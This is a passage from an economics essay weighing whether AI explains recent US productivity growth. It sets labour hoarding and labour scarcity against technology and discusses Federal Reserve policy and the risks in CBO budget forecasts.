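(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 40%

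which is higher than before but still less than even. The United States has had too few productivity booms for anyone to know the true percentages.

The two measures have diverged further since then. Adjusted TFP fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in both the first and second quarters of 2026, so the 21% figure would probably be lower today. Output per hour was weak early in the year and strong in the third quarter.

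### Slow hiring or better technology?

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thinks the apparent productivity boom mostly reflects the labour market. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS in July 2026, he notes that growth in output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% since 2022. Output grew no faster than before, but annual growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% to about 5% a year.

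Luck's explanation is labour hoarding. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and afterwards they could grow without hiring many more. The industries that kept the most surplus workers had the biggest slowdown in hours growth after 2022. Luck also tested six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None predicted where hours growth slowed or where productivity accelerated up to 2024. Luck adds that adjusted TFP grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and the newer figure of −0.42% supports the same point.

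The argument about hours and output is partly arithmetic, because productivity growth must rise if hours grow more slowly while output grows at the same rate, whether the cause is labour hoarding or machines replacing workers. Luck recognises this but notes that capital growth slowed too, which would be odd if companies were buying labour-saving technology on a large scale.

This and Sytsma's finding that capital deepening added about 0.9 points a year to productivity growth from 2023, up from 0.3 in the 2010s, can both be right, because capital deepening depends on capital per hour worked. Suppose growth in capital slows from 3% to 2.7% a year and growth in hours slows from 1.8% to 0.5%. Capital per hour then grows 2.2% a year instead of 1.2%, even though companies are adding equipment more slowly. Some of the capital deepening that people attribute to the AI build-out may therefore be another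 result of slow hiring.

Labour hoarding is a less convincing explanation for the slow hiring. For it to account for the whole acceleration in productivity growth, 1.1 points a year for three years, companies would have to have employed about 3.3% more labour in 2021 than they could use, or more than 4 million workers. Yet in early 2022 US employers were advertising a record number of vacancies, about 12 million. Surplus workers from 2021 also can't explain much of the growth in 2026.

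A shortage of new workers fits the recent data better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that employment was flat in November 2026, but unemployment had fallen from 4.5% to 4.0% in a year. If companies had been cutting workers they didn't need, unemployment would more likely have risen. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics attributes weak growth in hours to slow growth in the labour force. Hours rose 0.2% in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026), although Luck says they are falling.

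If workers are scarce, companies that keep growing must be using more equipment, better methods or more effort. The San Francisco Fed's figures suggest they are using more equipment and effort. Technology may therefore not be the main cause, as Luck argues, even if Luck is wrong about hoarding. Luck also presents adjusted TFP as independent support for the hoarding explanation, but Fernald designed the adjustment partly to remove the effects of labour hoarding, so the two findings overlap.

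The main weakness of the industry comparison is that it ends in 2024, when fewer than one in ten US businesses used AI. If the staff of a heavily exposed industry had used AI for 5% of their work that year and saved a fifth of the time on that work, their productivity would have risen by about 1%, which is easy to miss in an industry's yearly figures.

Luck's result therefore rules out only a large early effect. It is useful evidence that AI did not start the acceleration, and Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude that the recent pickup probably has causes older than the spread of generative AI. But Luck's result provides very little evidence about 2025 and 2026. Economists likewise could not show that the heaviest computer users had improved most until Stiroh had data for the whole 1990s boom.

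### Where gains from AI may already be visible

Those who think AI's productivity gains have begun to appear can point to the information sector, which includes software publishers, internet companies, telecom and media. Since generative AI arrived, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than the whole economy's, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so gains should appear in this sector first. In the 1990s, too, much of the early improvement came from the industries that made the new technology.

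Controlled studies have found gains on particular tasks, and companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, as the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) shows. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate that national productivity has grown 1.9% more since late 2022 than its earlier trend implied. It also reports that Erik Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7% and took it as a sign that companies were starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI. If adoption keeps rising and statistics miss the intangible capital behind the J-curve, weak TFP figures are not a good reason to dismiss this evidence.

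It is a reasonable case for gains in one sector, but it doesn't extend far beyond it. Internet companies cut many jobs after hiring too freely in 2021, which would have raised their output per hour without AI. Executives also have an obvious reason to tell investors that their AI spending is paying off. And the sector is small. If it produces 6% of business output and its productivity grows 5 points a year faster than before, national growth rises by

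0.06 × 5 = 0.3

points a year. That would be worth having, but it would be hard to find in the national figures.

Britain provides another check, because it has had no comparable boom in data centres. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that British output per hour grew 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, more than in the United States, while hours fell 0.5%. This growth could come from AI, since British companies can use AI that runs abroad, or from a weak job market. The figures also rely on a new way of measuring hours. A year earlier, Capital Economics had cited America's lead over other rich countries as a reason to think that the AI boom was bringing lasting benefits. American productivity has still grown more since 2019, by about 16% against Britain's 8.8%, but much of that lead opened up before generative AI.

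### From a faster task to the whole economy

Large gains on single tasks can easily coexist with a small national gain. The working time that AI saves across the economy is roughly

share of working time on tasks AI can help with × share of that time in which people use it × time saved when they do

Sytsma cites an experiment in which management consultants finished tasks 25% faster with AI. Suppose that AI can save 25% of the time on tasks that make up 30% of all working hours, and that people use it for a quarter of them. The national saving is

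0.30 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 1.9%

If the country took five years to get there, productivity growth would be about 0.4 percentage points a year higher. The result is very sensitive to each number.

| Tasks AI can help with | Share where people use it | Time saved | Hours saved | Extra productivity growth over five years, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.15 |
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 1.9% | 0.4 |
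| 50% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 2.6 |

The boom in the last row would be bigger than that of the 1990s. It would require AI to help with more tasks, people to use it for most of those tasks, and each use to save more time. Agents that finish long tasks on their own could raise all three numbers at once, so a small effect in 2026 does not rule out a large one by 2031.

These calculations assume that people turn all the time they save into more output, but the rest of the job often prevents this. Coding assistants have doubled programmers' speed on some tasks, but a programmer who spends 30% of the week writing code saves only 15% of the week. Output can then rise by at most 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18), and only if colleagues can review and release the extra code. AI can also waste time. Sytsma cites a 2025 study in which it slowed experienced developers on complex work, though they believed it had made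 them faster.

People may also take some of the gain as leisure. A study of 200,000 US households, described by Rogelberg, found that generative AI made online chores, such as planning a trip, 76% to 176% more efficient. People spent the time they saved with friends or watching television, a benefit that GDP does not include.

### What executives and economists expect

The same arithmetic helps explain why most firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey noticed no effect from AI. If AI cut the time for each task by a quarter, the executives' hour and a half of weekly use replaced two hours of work and saved half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week. A manager could gain that much without noticing. The survey is therefore good evidence against large gains in the three years before early 2026, but not against small ones.

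The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years, with about half of the gain coming from employing fewer people. Rogelberg reports that they expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%. Employees in a separate survey expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

Nearly all the economists surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expected AI to raise productivity, but estimates of how much differ enormously. The table shows these differences, with each forecast extended to ten years.

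| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Extra output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Low end of the range Sytsma cites, to 2040 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Executives' three-year forecast, if it continued | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| High end of the range Sytsma cites, to 2040 | 1.5 | 16% |

Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, multiplied the same kinds of numbers as in the example above. The estimate assumes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that companies would find it profitable for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut their cost by about 14%:

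0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.7%

Acemoglu lowered his estimate of AI's productivity gain to about 0.5% because the evidence of AI's benefits so far came mainly from easy tasks. The evidence behind his assumptions predates capable agents. If companies used AI for 60% of the affected tasks and saved 30% on them, the estimated gain would be 3.6%. His method also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which account for much of the difference between cautious and optimistic forecasts.

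### Greenspan's judgement and the Fed in 2026

The Federal Reserve has to decide how fast the economy can grow without causing inflation, and it can't wait ten years for good data. In 1996 unemployment was low, many officials feared inflation, and standard models implied higher interest rates. Greenspan, who distrusted the official productivity figures, argued for waiting.

Invented numbers can illustrate his reasoning. If hourly pay rises 4% and productivity rises 1%, the labour cost of each unit of output rises about 3%. If companies raise prices by only 2%, their profit margins should shrink. If margins widen instead, productivity is probably growing faster than 1%, and margins were widening at the time. Daly adds that Greenspan looked for confirmation in individual companies. Shops were using computers to hold less stock, and trucking firms were using satellite navigation to avoid driving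 empty. The Fed raised its rate only once in 1996 and 1997, by a quarter of a point, and the boom continued with little inflation. Greenspan was right about productivity, but he was also lucky, as Daly notes that deregulation, cheaper imports and stable food and energy prices helped to hold inflation down.

The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion in 2026. The labour cost of each unit of output rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Times of Oman. Productivity rose 2.1%, so hourly pay must have risen about 4.5%. Pay rose only 1.0% after inflation, so consumer prices must have risen about 3.5%. Prices therefore rose faster than labour costs, which is enough to explain high profits without any unmeasured productivity growth. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is only a rough test, because consumer prices also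 include energy and imports, but it shows no sign of the contradiction that Greenspan noticed.

Fed officials have nevertheless drawn on the 1990s. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) reports that Fed chair Kevin Warsh described "a race" between efficiency gains, which hold prices down, and AI investment, which pushes up the price of everything from land to laptops. So far, investment seems to be ahead. *SF FedViews* (Li, 2026) reports that inflation reached 3.7% in July, above the Fed's 2% target, though partly because of energy prices. Daly is more careful about the comparison. She says the 1990s do not provide a playbook and advises studying individual companies for early signs of change, as Greenspan did.

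Klein objects that even a real productivity boom might require higher interest rates. If new technology makes investment more profitable, more companies want to borrow, and a rate that used to be neutral becomes too low. Keeping rates there could turn a boom into a bubble. The Fed raised rates from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, but by then the telecom companies had already borrowed most of the money they would lose.

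### What each mistake would cost

If the Fed fails to recognise a real boom, it will keep rates too high. If the economy can grow 3% a year but the Fed holds it to 2% for two years, output will end up about 2% lower than it could have been, a loss of roughly $640 billion a year, and fewer people will have jobs. If the Fed instead expects 3% when only 2% is possible, spending will exceed what companies can produce and inflation will rise. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has argued that this kind of mistake contributed to the inflation of the 1970s, when policymakers were slow to see that productivity growth had fallen. Overestimating growth is probably the more dangerous error in 2026 because inflation is already above target. The Fed can lower rates within weeks if a boom becomes clear, whereas bringing down entrenched inflation has usually required a recession.

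In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time, according to CSIS. CBO estimates that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in yearly productivity growth changes federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck calculates that borrowing will be $1.1 trillion higher than forecast if half of the recent slowdown in hours reverses, and $2.2 trillion higher if all of it does.

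The $2.2 trillion is not the cost of being wrong about AI alone. It corresponds to a fall in productivity growth of

$2.2 trillion ÷ $300 billion × 0.1 ≈ 0.7

points a year, and to be that far off, CBO must have assumed that nearly all of the recent acceleration would last, whatever its cause. If AI's contribution falls short by 0.2 points, the error is $600 billion. Underestimating AI by the same amount would leave the government with $600 billion less debt than it expected. Congress might then have cut useful programmes or raised taxes unnecessarily, but it could reverse those decisions more easily than it could repay the extra debt.

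The dot-com boom shows that budget forecasts can fail even while productivity grows strongly. In January 2001 CBO forecast surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, but the government ran large deficits. Productivity growth stayed strong until the middle of the decade, after the deficits had begun. Tax cuts, wars and two recessions caused much of the shortfall, and tax revenue from capital gains collapsed along with share prices. A government that relies on AI to pay its bills could likewise be right about productivity and still lose revenue if AI shares fall.
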